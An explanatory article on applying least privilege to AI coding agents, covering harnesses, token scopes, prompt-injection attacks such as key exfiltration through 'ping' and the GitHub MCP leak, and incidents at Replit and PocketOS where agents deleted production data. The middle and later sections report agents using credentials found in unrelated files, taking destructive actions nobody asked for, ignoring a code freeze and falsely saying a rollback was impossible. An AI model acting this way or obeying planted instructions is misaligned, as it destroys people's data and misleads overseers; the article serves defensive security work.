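# Least-privilege access for AI agents: separating development from production and limiting what automated tools can change

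## AI agents, credentials and the principle of least privilege

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing and running tools over several steps. A tool is an operation the agent can call, such as running a command, reading a file or querying a database. Programmers use agents to write and repair software, and some also let them operate the servers and databases a business depends on.

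An AI agent's error can do more damage than a chatbot's wrong answer, because the agent may delete a file or change a customer's record if its tools and accounts permit it. One way to limit the damage is least privilege, the principle that a program or person should have only the access its task requires. Organisations have applied this principle to staff and ordinary software for decades, but it is harder to apply to agents, mainly because nobody can list beforehand what a given task will require.

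### One request through a coding agent

Suppose a developer opens a terminal (a window for typing commands), starts a coding agent in a project's folder, and types "fix the failing test".

A language model by itself only produces text, so it cannot run a test. A program around it, called the harness, offers it tools, applies permission rules and runs its tool calls. The AI company Anthropic describes its coding agent, Claude Code, as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

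The harness begins by sending the model the developer's request, together with a list of tools and a description of each. The model then either writes a final message or asks for a tool call. The worked example in Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* concerns a file named auth.ts and runs as follows:

1. The model asks to run the project's tests. The harness runs the command and returns the output, which shows three failures.
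2. The model asks to read the source file and the file of tests. The harness returns the contents of both.
3. The model asks for an edit to the source file and then for another run of the tests. All three pass.
4. The model writes a closing message and asks for no tool, which ends the loop.

The harness checks each request before it is executed. An operator can let some tools run automatically, block others and require approval for the rest. A rule can also cover part of a tool, for example by allowing only commands that begin with "npm", a common package manager. Approval can come from a person or from software. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, interactive sessions in recent versions of Claude Code start by default in a mode where a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and risky, reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones instead of asking the user.

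When a tool call is refused, the model receives the refusal as the result of the call and, as Anthropic notes, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Blocking one tool therefore does not reliably prevent an action that the model can also perform with another tool.

Some tools come from outside the harness. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. A developer might add one so that the agent can query a database or read a bug tracker, but the harness does not necessarily confine it. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, for example, has a sandbox that enforces limits on file and network access. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains that this sandbox applies only to the command-running tool that Codex itself provides, so MCP servers have to enforce their own guardrails.

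After every call, the harness appends the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. Bolin writes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back to the user. This matters for security because a person is unlikely to look closely at each step, and because whatever a tool returns, including text that a stranger wrote, becomes part of the input the model uses to choose its next action.

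### Credentials, tokens and scope

Once the harness's check allows a call to run, the credential the call uses determines what it can do. A credential is a password, key or token that lets its holder act on a system.

When the agent runs the tests, the command runs on the developer's computer under the developer's user account. Anthropic says this means the agent can run any command the developer could, including version control, package managers and system utilities. Many of these programs save a login after its first use, and a cloud provider's command-line program will normally use the saved login whether the developer or the agent started it. An agent started in a developer's terminal therefore usually inherits that developer's logins, although nobody decided to grant them, and its requests appear to the cloud provider to come from the developer.

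A token is a string of characters that a service issues and then accepts as proof of permission. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defined a "capability" as an unforgeable ticket that serves as incontestable proof of the presenter's authority over the object it names. Many of today's tokens work similarly. The service checks the token but not who is presenting it, so a token that a developer pasted into a settings file will work for any person or program that reads the file.

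The scope of a credential is the set of operations and resources for which it is valid. For example, an agent with a token that only allows reading one code repository can fetch that repository's files, but the service will refuse if the agent tries to change a file or open a different repository. The service enforces this limit regardless of the agent's prompt or the quality of the model. A token that covers the whole account does not provide this protection, and neither does a narrow token if the agent can also reach a broader one. The next section therefore distinguishes an agent's formal permissions from its effective authority, meaning everything it can cause to happen.

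### Development, staging and production

Software teams normally run several copies of the same system. Programmers change and try out code in the development copy, often on their own machines and with invented data. The team runs the last tests before a release in staging, a copy made as similar to the real system as is practical. Production is the live system, with the data that customers depend on.

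Emptying a development database costs a developer perhaps an hour of work. The same command in production deletes customer records, which the business may lose for good if its backups fail. Very often the only difference between the two cases is an address or a credential in a settings file. At PocketOS, a company discussed in a later section, an agent deleted live data.

As a safety feature, Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so the developer can reverse a bad edit. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code cannot undo actions on remote systems this way, such as changes to databases and deployments.

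An agent should need nothing from production to repair a failing test. But if the developer who asked for the repair also looks after the live service and logged in to it that morning, the agent may have access to production throughout the task.

### The principle and three companions

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote about computers shared by several people who should not all have the same authority. In their opening example, an airline's reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, while a boarding agent may also print the full passenger list for his flight.

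"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" lists least privilege as one of eight design principles. Every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves investigators with fewer programs to examine if someone misuses a privilege. The argument applies even without an attacker, so it suits AI agents, where much of the worry is that well-meant work will go wrong.

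Three of the other principles bear directly on the controls in later sections.

The principle of fail-safe defaults is that a system should deny access unless a rule permits it. Saltzer and Schroeder defend this by comparing how lists of permitted and forbidden actions fail. If an entry is missing from a list of permitted actions, the system refuses something legitimate and a user soon complains. The same omission from a list of forbidden actions makes the system allow something it should not, and nobody may notice in normal use.

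Complete mediation means checking that every access to every object is authorised. "The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" is sceptical of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because permissions may have changed since. A developer who tells a harness to stop asking about a certain command creates this kind of remembered result.

Separation of privilege means that, where feasible, an action should need two keys, as a bank's safe-deposit box does. If different people or programs hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the box. For an AI agent, a deletion might require both the agent's request and a second credential that the agent does not hold.

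In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) judged that least privilege and separation of privilege had become staples of information security, while complete mediation had failed to thrive. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, so a design that violates one should be re-examined but is not necessarily flawed.

Saltzer and Schroeder also held in their 1975 paper that mechanisms have little value as protection if they prevent mistakes but anyone can bypass them on purpose. An instruction to an agent such as "do not touch production" is one such mechanism. It may well reduce mistakes and is easy to add, but it does not remove the agent's access.

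### Three routes to harm

An agent with more access than it needs can do damage by mistake, by overreach or because someone has hijacked it.

An agent makes an honest mistake when it gets the facts wrong, for example by resetting a database shared by the whole team because it believes the database is a private test copy.

An agent overreaches when, in trying to complete a user's request, it does more than the user asked for. For example, an agent that lacks permission to complete a step might find someone else's token in a file and use it. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour and gives a similar example, as well as one of an agent that deletes something it judged to be in the way. The company considers such behaviour tricky to catch because the agent's reasoning is not hostile and each step resembles ordinary problem-solving.

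In a prompt injection, someone plants text in material the agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. For example, a stranger files a bug report that includes a request to send the project's passwords to a web address, and the agent investigating the bug sends them.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) collects eleven attacks on real products, most of which begin with prompt injection. In one, instructions hidden in a code file led Claude Code to read secret keys from a settings file and send them to an attacker. The harness required human approval for many commands that could transmit data, but not for "ping", which tests whether a computer is reachable. The attack sent the keys out inside the address that "ping" looked up. In another, a malicious ticket in the project tracker Jira caused the code editor Cursor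 to leak secrets from the repository and cloud credentials from the developer's own files. That attack worked only where the developer had switched off approval for the Jira tools or set the editor to run without asking.

Christodorescu and colleagues doubt that developers can fully prevent prompt injection by training a model to treat its user's instructions as commands and everything else as data. An agent has to follow some of the instructions it reads, such as those in a tool's documentation. Even a model that ignored every planted command would still base its actions on planted facts. Training also makes good behaviour only probable, and a patient attacker can probe for exceptions. The researchers conclude that any defence against prompt injection will need least-privilege access control, combined with better separation of instructions from data.

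By their analysis, six of the eleven attacks involved a breach of least privilege, and all eleven involved information flowing somewhere it should not have gone. Tighter access would have narrowed or stopped some of these attacks but left others largely unchanged.

An access limit is useful because it works regardless of why an agent attempts a harmful action. If the agent's token can only read, the agent cannot use it to delete anything, whether the attempt came from a mistake, overreach or injected instructions. By contrast, a filter for hostile text does not prevent overreach, and a more capable model may make fewer mistakes but still be open to injection.

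### Why agents strain the principle

People can work out in advance what access a conventional program needs. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of Android apps. An app does a fixed set of things. Its developer selects permissions from a list, the user sees them on installation, and an analyst can inspect the code to check whether the app needs those permissions.

None of that carries over neatly to an agent, because there is no fixed program to inspect. The model in effect writes a new one for each request. A test may fail because of a typing error in one file, a change in the layout of a database, or an outdated library that the agent has to replace by downloading a newer version. When the developer types the request, the cause is still unknown.

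An agent's access also has to change as the conversation moves on. In an example from the same paper, a user asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but have no access to anything else in the user's session. The user then asks for a summary of the issue, so the agent no longer needs write access. Somebody or something has to work out the new permissions. The safe method is to wipe the agent's working memory first, but the agent then loses everything it has learned so far. If the memory stays, the new permissions may depend on text that an attacker planted during the earlier task.

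When there is no app developer to set a policy, whoever writes the prompt has to do it, and that person may have no security expertise. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that agents typically have access to all their tools, whether or not the current task requires them. They quote OpenAI's guidance to enable only the connectors needed for the current task. This is sound advice, but it requires the user to apply least privilege by hand every time.

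An agent can misuse access even when it needs that access for its task. For example, a coding agent may need a secret key to upload finished software to a server. Access control can grant or deny the agent this key, but it cannot ensure that the agent uses it only for the upload.

These difficulties concern the exact minimum, but a much rougher limit can be useful. A developer who cannot predict the steps of a repair can still be confident that it will not involve deleting the customer database.

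## What an agent is permitted to do and what it can cause

An agent with a read-only token can still change live data if a stronger login sits in a file it can open. To describe such cases, people need separate terms for what somebody decided to allow and what the agent can bring about. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, define four:

- A permission is an authorised operation on a resource. It is a pair, such as "read" and "the issues of one repository".
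- A grant is a policy decision that confers one or more permissions.
- A credential represents granted permissions or enables its holder to exercise them.
- An agent's effective authority at a given moment is the set of operation–resource pairs it can cause the deployment to perform, directly or through a credential or tool server in its reach.

Suppose a company grants an agent read access to a staging database. The agent runs commands on a laptop where a developer's production login is still active. Nobody granted the agent permission to delete production records, but it can delete them until the login expires.

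Let A be the agent's effective authority and N the set of pairs its task needs. The excess authority is A − N, meaning everything in A that is not in N. If A lacks any pair in N, the agent cannot finish the task. Least privilege aims for A to equal N.

A, what the agent can cause, is hard to measure in practice. Parkinson and colleagues point out that the component issuing credentials can count only the authority it has issued. A also includes authority from credentials already inside tools and from tokens that tool servers keep. A list of an agent's grants will therefore often understate A.

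Excess permissions were common long before AI agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's analysis in which accounts across several cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. They also cite a study that found 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. The 1% figure probably overstates the excess, since some unused permissions exist for emergencies.

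### One token on GitHub

GitHub is a site where programmers keep code in repositories, each with a list of issues (bug reports and requests). A user can let a program act on GitHub by creating a personal access token for it. Older tokens, called "classic", get their permissions from broad scopes, such as "repo".

According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, the "repo" scope gives full access to public and private repositories, including permission to read and write code and to manage collaborators and webhooks (automatic messages to an outside address). It also covers some of the resources of the user's organisation, such as projects and team memberships. A scope never exceeds the user's own access, so the same scope allows much more in an administrator's token than in a trainee's. When GitHub (2022) introduced a narrower kind of token, it noted that classic tokens give access to every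 repository the user can access and can remain valid indefinitely.

Parkinson and colleagues consider a coding assistant that connects to GitHub's MCP server with a classic token of this kind. The server gives the agent roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and the token lets it use them on any repository the user can access. If the user asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository, the agent needs two read-only tools on that repository.

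Suppose the user can reach 20 repositories, and count each combination of a tool and a repository as one pair. Some tools do not act on a repository, so the numbers only show the scale. A then contains 40 × 20 = 800 pairs and N contains 2. The excess is 798 pairs, including all 320 that allow writing. The table compares this with narrower tokens under the same assumptions.

| Token | Pairs available | Pairs that can write | Excess for the summary |
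|---|---|---|---|
| Classic, "repo" scope, 20 repositories | 800 | 320 | 798 |
| Read-only, 20 repositories | 480 | 0 | 478 |
| Read and write, one repository | 40 | 16 | 38 |
| Read-only, one repository | 24 | 0 | 22 |

The counts measure how far access extends, but not how dangerous it is. An agent with a read-only token for all 20 repositories cannot damage any code, but it can read every private repository.

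Classic scopes make it difficult to limit an agent to reading. GitHub (2026) lists "repo" in its README for the MCP server as the required scope even for tools that only read, such as the one that fetches the logs of automated jobs. A user who wants the agent to read those logs must therefore give it a token that can also write. The newer "fine-grained" tokens avoid this by letting the user set each of more than 50 permissions to no access, read, or read and write. However, GitHub warns in *Managing your personal access tokens* that they cannot do everything a classic token can.

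The list of tools is not a reliable measure of authority either. Since January, GitHub's server has hidden any tool that a classic token's scopes do not allow (GitHub, 2026), but hiding tools does not reduce what the token permits. If the agent can also run commands and read the file where the user keeps the token, it can send requests directly to GitHub. It could then change webhooks or collaborators even if the server offers no tool for that.

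### The confused deputy

An agent can also cause harm when somebody else directs how it uses its authority. The classic account of this problem is *The Confused Deputy* (1988), in which Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler that let them name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in a system directory, so the company's programmers had given it permission to write to files there. The billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and Tymshare lost the billing information.

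Hardy traces the loss to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and the licence, with no way to specify which one applied to which file. He rejects simple checks. If the compiler could not write to the system directory, users with a legitimate reason to put output there would be blocked. If it checked for the billing file by name, somebody would have to update the check for every new sensitive file.

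His remedy is the capability, the unforgeable ticket that Saltzer and Schroeder described. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use a separate one for its statistics. A user with no right to change the billing file would not have a capability for that file, and so could not give one to the compiler.

An agent that reads a stranger's bug report is in a similar position to the compiler. It holds its user's authority, and the stranger's text may influence how it uses that authority. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt injection as untrusted content borrowing a human user's authority. It argues that, besides checking the credential, the system should establish whose authority an action exercises and for what task.

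Hardy's remedy is harder to apply to a language model. In the compiler, writing statistics and writing debugging output were separate operations, so a programmer could attach the right capability to each. A model receives the user's request and the stranger's text together. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that models cannot reliably judge how important an instruction is by where it came from. The operator can still limit the agent's credentials to what the user's task involves, so that a stranger has less authority to misuse.

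### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", uses "lethal trifecta" for three features that together let an attacker steal data:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate externally.

An agent that can read untrusted content, access private data and send data outside the system can follow a planted instruction to fetch the data and send it to an attacker. The theft fails if the agent lacks any one of these three abilities.

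Users can easily combine private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out without noticing. An email tool provides both private data and untrusted content, since anyone can write to the inbox. A tool that loads an image from the web can send information out in the image's address. Willison says vendors have usually fixed such attacks in their own products by closing the outward channel, but they cannot do this for users who combine tools from several suppliers.

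The GitHub token described above supplies everything the attack needs, as Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated. The security company set up an account with several private repositories and a public one, then posted an issue containing planted instructions in the public repository, as any stranger could. When the user asked an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus about the repository's issues, the agent read the instructions, collected private information and published it in a pull request, a proposed code change that anyone could read. The leak included the user's salary, a plan to move to South America and details of the private repositories.

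Invariant Labs, which sells products that detect such flows, staged this attack as a demonstration. By default, the application it used asks the user to confirm each tool call, although the company says many users choose "Always Allow". Even so, the attack did not rely on a bug in GitHub's server that GitHub could correct, because every request was within the token's scope. According to Parkinson and colleagues, a fine-grained token with read access to the public repository alone would have prevented the attack.

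Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a design rule and broadens it. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs
- it can access sensitive systems or private data
- it can change state or communicate externally.

A session lasts until the agent restarts with an empty working memory. If a task needs all three properties, Meta says a person or another reliable check must supervise the agent.

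Meta gives the example of an assistant that manages someone's email. The developer could let it read messages only from trusted senders, or run it in a test environment without access to the real inbox. The developer could also let it send messages only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the mention of changing state because his trifecta covers only data theft. He later updated the piece with a reservation: an agent with untrusted input and the power to change state can do harm even without access to private data. For instance, a stranger's comment might lead an agent to insert faulty code into a public project that thousands of people download.

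The rule also does not prevent mistakes. One of Meta's compliant designs is an internal coding agent that can change some production systems, while filters keep untrusted text away from it. That agent could still mistake a production database for a test copy and delete it. Meta acknowledges that the rule is not sufficient protection against agent mistakes or excessive privileges, and presents it as a supplement to least privilege.

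### Permissions spread over several agents

A company can apply the Rule of Two to each of its agents separately and still create the dangerous combination when the agents work together. Suppose a support agent reads customers' emails and writes tickets, and an operations agent reads those tickets and repairs the production database. An instruction that a customer plants in an email could reach the operations agent through a ticket, even though that agent never sees the email. The operations agent's developers may regard tickets as trustworthy because they come from inside the company.

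*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that reviews of individual permissions miss such chains. It proposes "least autonomy", which considers the authority that could arise when an agent's permissions combine with those of other agents it can influence. It also highlights gatekeeping, where an agent cannot read sensitive data itself but can approve someone else's access to it.

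His method produces a map of agents, with an arrow from one agent to another only if they have a point of contact. This exists if the first can write to something the second can read, or if the two can communicate directly. Direct communication counts in both directions because the reply to a delegated task may contain an injected instruction. The arrow also requires a score at or above a threshold that the company's security staff choose.

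The score measures how far apart the agents' resources lie in the company's structure, which Parisel represents as a tree. The basic distance between two resources is 2^−(2D + 1), where D is the depth of the lowest branch that contains both, and the whole company is at depth 0. A factor between 1 and 2 raises this distance for sensitive resources. When the contact is a shared resource, the score is the largest distance between anything the first agent can write and anything the second can read.

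In the example, suppose support and operations are separate departments. The support agent writes to the ticket queue in support, and the operations agent reads the database in operations. The only branch containing both the queue and the database is the whole company, so D is 0 and the score is between 1/2 and 1. If everything the operations agent could read were inside the support department, D would be at least 1 and the score at most 1/4. A threshold of 1/2 would keep the link between departments and drop the one inside support.

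Parisel then counts an agent's "effective autonomy" as its own actions plus those of every agent it can reach by following the arrows. He stresses that this measures exposure. An arrow does not prove that data flows between two agents or that one can command the other. The operations agent, for example, might well ignore an instruction in a ticket. The map is more useful for choosing which connections to examine than for estimating the chance of harm. In their review, Surapani and colleagues name limits on combined actions as one of the two main unresolved gaps.

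### The argument for least privilege

The case for narrowing an agent's access runs as follows:

1. Agents sometimes act wrongly.
2. The damage they do cannot exceed their effective authority.
3. Instructions do not reduce that authority.
4. Reducing the authority therefore lowers the worst case.

There is little reason to doubt that agents sometimes act wrongly, and defences against hijacking have a poor record. Willison describes a study in which researchers from several AI companies and elsewhere tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. They adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

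An agent's effective authority includes everything it can cause the deployment to do, so the damage it does through the deployment cannot exceed that authority, almost by definition. It is hard to know everything that authority includes, and a company that counts only the permissions it granted has not limited all of it. An agent can also cause damage through people. An agent without access to production can suggest a disastrous command, and a developer who has that access may run it.

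An instruction such as "do not touch production" leaves the agent's access in place, and so does the training that Christodorescu and colleagues discuss. Both may make accidents less frequent, which is worthwhile, but the worst possible accident stays the same. A later section covers experiments on how far models follow such instructions.

Removing permissions from an agent cannot increase the worst harm it can cause, because anything it can do with fewer permissions it could also do with more. But the worst case improves only if the removal blocks every way of causing that harm. If the worst thing an agent can do is delete the customer database, withdrawing 300 harmless permissions leaves the worst case unchanged. The agent can still complete its task as long as it keeps every permission the task needs.

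### Objections

Sometimes the access a task requires is enough to cause serious harm. An agent that restructures the table of customer records in production must be able to change that table, so it could also ruin it. Parkinson and colleagues also warn that shortening the time an agent holds access does not reduce the possible harm proportionally, because an agent can disclose a secret in seconds. They would forbid authority whose misuse nobody can undo, or require approval for each use. Least privilege alone does not solve this problem, but it helps. For example, the agent restructuring the table does not need access to the backups, and if it cannot reach them, the company can use them to restore the table.

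Nobody knows exactly what an agent will need before it starts. In Parkinson and colleagues' example, a GitHub user asks for a summary of issues and then for a repair to a failing build, which requires writing code. The next task may involve another repository. A fixed set of permissions that covers all three tasks gives the agent more access than any one of them needs. If the operator sets the permissions too narrowly, the agent has to keep asking for more, and users are likely to approve broad increases so that the work can continue.

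However, the argument does not require an exact value of N. Any set that contains N and is smaller than A is enough. In the illustrative count, a token that can read and write one repository would cover both the summary and the repair, with 40 pairs instead of 800. A later section examines methods that change an agent's access as its work proceeds, including the "elastic" privilege budget that Parkinson and colleagues propose.

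Combinations of permissions are harder to assess, because the worst harm they allow together may be far greater than the worst that any one allows alone. Programmers routinely read issues, read private repositories and open pull requests. A reviewer who considers these permissions separately could reasonably approve all three, and the agent could then publish the private code. Removing permissions still cannot make the worst case worse, but the reviewer has to look at the whole set to decide which to remove.

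Withdrawing access may also come too late. Suppose an agent reads private code, loses that access, and then gains permission to write to a public repository. It never had both permissions at once, but the code is still in its working memory, so the agent can publish it. The design by Parkinson and colleagues therefore checks each new request against everything the agent has had access to during the session. This also blocks some legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public repository, unless the owner approves an exception or a trusted process clears the material first.

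## Keeping development credentials apart from production

Few development tasks need access to production, so it is usually the easiest excess permission to recognise. It is also usually the most valuable to remove, which teams do by separating development from production.

Strict separation means that production accepts none of the credentials that an agent working in development can find or use. These include passwords in settings files, logins saved by command-line programs, tokens in forgotten files elsewhere on the computer, and credentials inside any tool the agent can call. A team can test the separation by collecting the credentials on a development machine, trying each one on a harmless production request, and checking that production rejects them all.

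A service checks only the credential it receives, so giving environments different names does not keep development access apart from production. A label such as "staging" helps people know which copy they are working on. Replit, whose platform lets people build and host applications with an AI agent, uses the name DATABASE_URL for the database address in both environments. This address leads to the development database in the workspace and to the production database in the published application. The workspace may also show a variable set to "production" while it uses the development database, because that variable describes Replit's own platform.

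Names can also mislead in the more dangerous direction. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, mentions an agent that deleted 87 tables after being asked to change a single field. The project's settings file pointed at production, and the database tool did not check for this.

### Replit: one database for everything

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was "vibe coding" an application with Replit's agent, describing in ordinary language what the software should do and letting the agent write the code. About nine days in, the agent deleted the application's live database.

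Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", during which nothing in production was to change. According to Fortune (2025), the agent ran destructive commands during the freeze and deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. SaaStr says Lemkin's team had given eleven warnings in capital letters against changing the code. The deleted data was real, although heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Lemkin called the product a demo application.

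The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll back the database. This was false, and he recovered the data himself, but he estimated that he still lost about 100 hours of work because of the episode.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it wrote that it had panicked on seeing empty query results. A model's explanation of its own conduct is text it generates on request, so this is weak evidence about the cause. The database setup is much better documented. Replit at that time used the same database for preview, testing and production, so an agent in a development session was always connected to live data and did not have to find a credential or get past a control to reach it. SaaStr accepts some blame for never having imagined this setup. The freeze was only an instruction, and SaaStr says users had no way to enforce one on Replit.

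Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible. In a statement quoted by The Stack, he said that over the weekend the company had started rolling out automatic separation of development and production databases "to prevent this categorically". Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes the feature as a beta. Replit also improved its restore function and began work on a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr welcomed the planning mode but doubted that it would enforce a freeze.

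According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database. Development sessions use a separate database, so the commands that emptied Lemkin's live tables would now empty a development copy instead. The agent can still read production data in most applications.

### PocketOS: a token in an unrelated file

PocketOS sells software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its data with Railway, a cloud provider, and had a staging environment as well as a production one. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives the founder's account of the deletion:

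1. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging when it met a credential mismatch.
2. It chose to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of storage that holds a database's files. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a token and found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of the company's services.
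4. It sent one deletion request, with this token, straight to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give the service instructions.
5. Railway accepted the token and deleted the production volume. The backups that Railway kept in the same volume disappeared with it.

The deletion took nine seconds. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It also quoted its rule against destructive commands, although the rule as quoted is about version-control commands and applies to storage only by analogy. Crane says the project also had its own safety rules.

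Unlike Lemkin, PocketOS had separate environments, but a single token bypassed the separation. The token was valid for everything in Crane's Railway account and could be read from staging, so anything that could read it there could use it to access production.

Reports disagree about the date of the deletion. Crane's post describes 23 April 2026 as "the day before our incident" and mentions a Friday afternoon, which puts the deletion on Friday 24 April. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also give the 24th. Good Morning America (2026) implies Saturday 25 April, because it places the deletion one day before a post Crane wrote on Sunday. But Crane describes Saturday as the morning after, when people arrived to collect cars and the rental companies had no record of their bookings.

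They also disagree about how much data PocketOS lost, mainly because Crane wrote his long post before the recovery, when he had restored a three-month-old backup and was rebuilding later bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. He then announced that Railway had recovered the data. Good Morning America dates the announcement to Sunday and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) to 27 April, a difference that time zones may explain. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the customer has "all their data" back, and Tom's Hardware says "apparently in full". PocketOS most likely recovered everything or nearly everything, though nobody outside the two companies seems to have checked.

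Railway could restore the data because it keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Crane and Jake Cooper, Railway's chief executive, agree that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact. By then, PocketOS had been without its recent data for about two days.

Crane and Railway also disagree about whether Crane could have made a safer token. Crane writes that every Railway token has full authority. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens for a single workspace, or for a single project and environment, and that Crane's token had the broadest scope available. Both may be largely right, because the narrower tokens Abdelwahab lists limit where a token works, and he mentions granular permissions only for a login method designed for third-party applications. Crane could probably have restricted the token to one environment, but not to domain changes. Abdelwahab concedes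 that the easiest way to create a token on Railway's token page gave it more access than the work required.

Railway has since changed its API so that users can undo a volume deletion for 48 hours, as they already could on its website. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) says the PocketOS deletion prompted the change. The company also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make each token's level of access clearer. Even with these changes, a broad token in a developer's files would still work in production.

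### Opus 5: a live database passed as a disposable one

*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, describes a developer who deliberately gave an agent, Claude Opus 5, direct access to the production database of a personal web project in July 2026. The developer let the agent run commands and repair problems with the database's structure. Supabase hosted the database, and the agent worked on it with Prisma, a tool for changing database structures.

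Prisma makes such changes through migrations, which are files of commands that run in order. To plan a new migration, the version in use had to replay all earlier ones in a disposable second database, called a "shadow database". Madden, who works for Prisma's maker, explains that the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking, because it should contain nothing of value. The agent ran a command that compares two database structures and gave the live database's address as the shadow database's address. Prisma erased the live database and began rebuilding it from an outdated folder of migrations.

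All 22 tables were affected, including those that held the site's users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. Two tables disappeared because the old migrations did not include them. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the event to 28 July and traces the account to the developer's Reddit post. Madden partly confirms it, describing a developer whose Supabase production tables were found empty in late July, ten minutes into an agent session. He relies on social media posts and does not name the model. The mechanism is therefore well established, but the model's identity and the list of losses come only from the developer.

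This looks like an honest mistake. The agent did not search for a credential, and a command for comparing structures does not sound like a deletion, so telling the agent not to delete anything might not have helped. If it had only had a development address, it would have erased a test copy instead.

Madden argues that such cases are failures of tools, while Antipov puts more weight on the developer's decision to give the agent unrestricted access. Prisma 8 prevents this particular accident because it has no shadow database and plans migrations without connecting to any database. But Madden concedes that no tool can stop a process that holds production credentials from opening its own connection and running arbitrary commands.

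### Separate cloud accounts

A company can keep production in a separate cloud account with its own logins and tokens. Production then rejects any token from the development account, whatever operations that token allows.

Separate accounts for staging and production would probably have stopped the last step at PocketOS, when an agent repairing staging deleted a production volume. The agent appears to have treated the volume as staging storage. In a separate staging account, any volume the agent found would have been a staging volume. The protection is not complete, because Crane's token was for managing domains and might have belonged to the production account anyway. An agent with such a token and the identifier of a production volume could still have deleted that volume.

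PocketOS would have needed a production account that the developer's everyday login could not access. Moving production to a second workspace would not have stopped this token, because Railway lets a user belong to several workspaces and an account-wide token works in all of them.

### A separate identity for the agent

The operator can give the agent its own user accounts on the computer and with the cloud provider, instead of running it under a developer's account.

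The account on the computer would have stopped the PocketOS agent's search if that account could not read the file containing the token. The account with the provider would not have been enough, because the agent used a token it had found instead of an identity assigned to it.

Giving an agent its own cloud identity is still useful, because the provider's logs then show which requests it made, and in an emergency the operator can cancel its access without locking out the developer. Abdelwahab says Railway's API treated the agent's request exactly as it would have treated one from a developer's command line or an automated release process. A separate identity doesn't limit permissions that somebody grants on purpose, so the Opus 5 agent could have done the same damage under its own name if the developer had given that identity the same write access.

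### Secrets outside the repository and the agent's environment

Programs need passwords and keys to run, and teams often keep these secrets in files next to the code. A secret store is a separate service that holds them and releases each one only to programs authorized to use it. The published application can then fetch its production password when it starts, and the development workspace never contains it.

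This would also have stopped the search at PocketOS, as long as it covered the whole machine. Crane says only that the token was in an unrelated file, and Abdelwahab says only that it was stored locally, so removing secrets from the code repository might not have removed it.

People also have to recognise which secrets are dangerous. Crane writes that his company would never have stored the token if it had known the token could delete volumes. A safer policy is to move every credential out of the agent's reach, including those that seem harmless.

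Secrets can also reach the agent through conversation. Replit tells users to compare two database addresses themselves rather than paste them into a chat, because the addresses contain the password.

### Short-lived credentials issued on request

Crane's token was still valid long after he had any immediate use for it. A service could instead issue each credential on request and set it to expire soon afterwards, perhaps in fifteen minutes.

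Under that arrangement, the token would have expired after the domain work. The PocketOS agent would still have looked for a token and found the file, but Railway would have refused the request.

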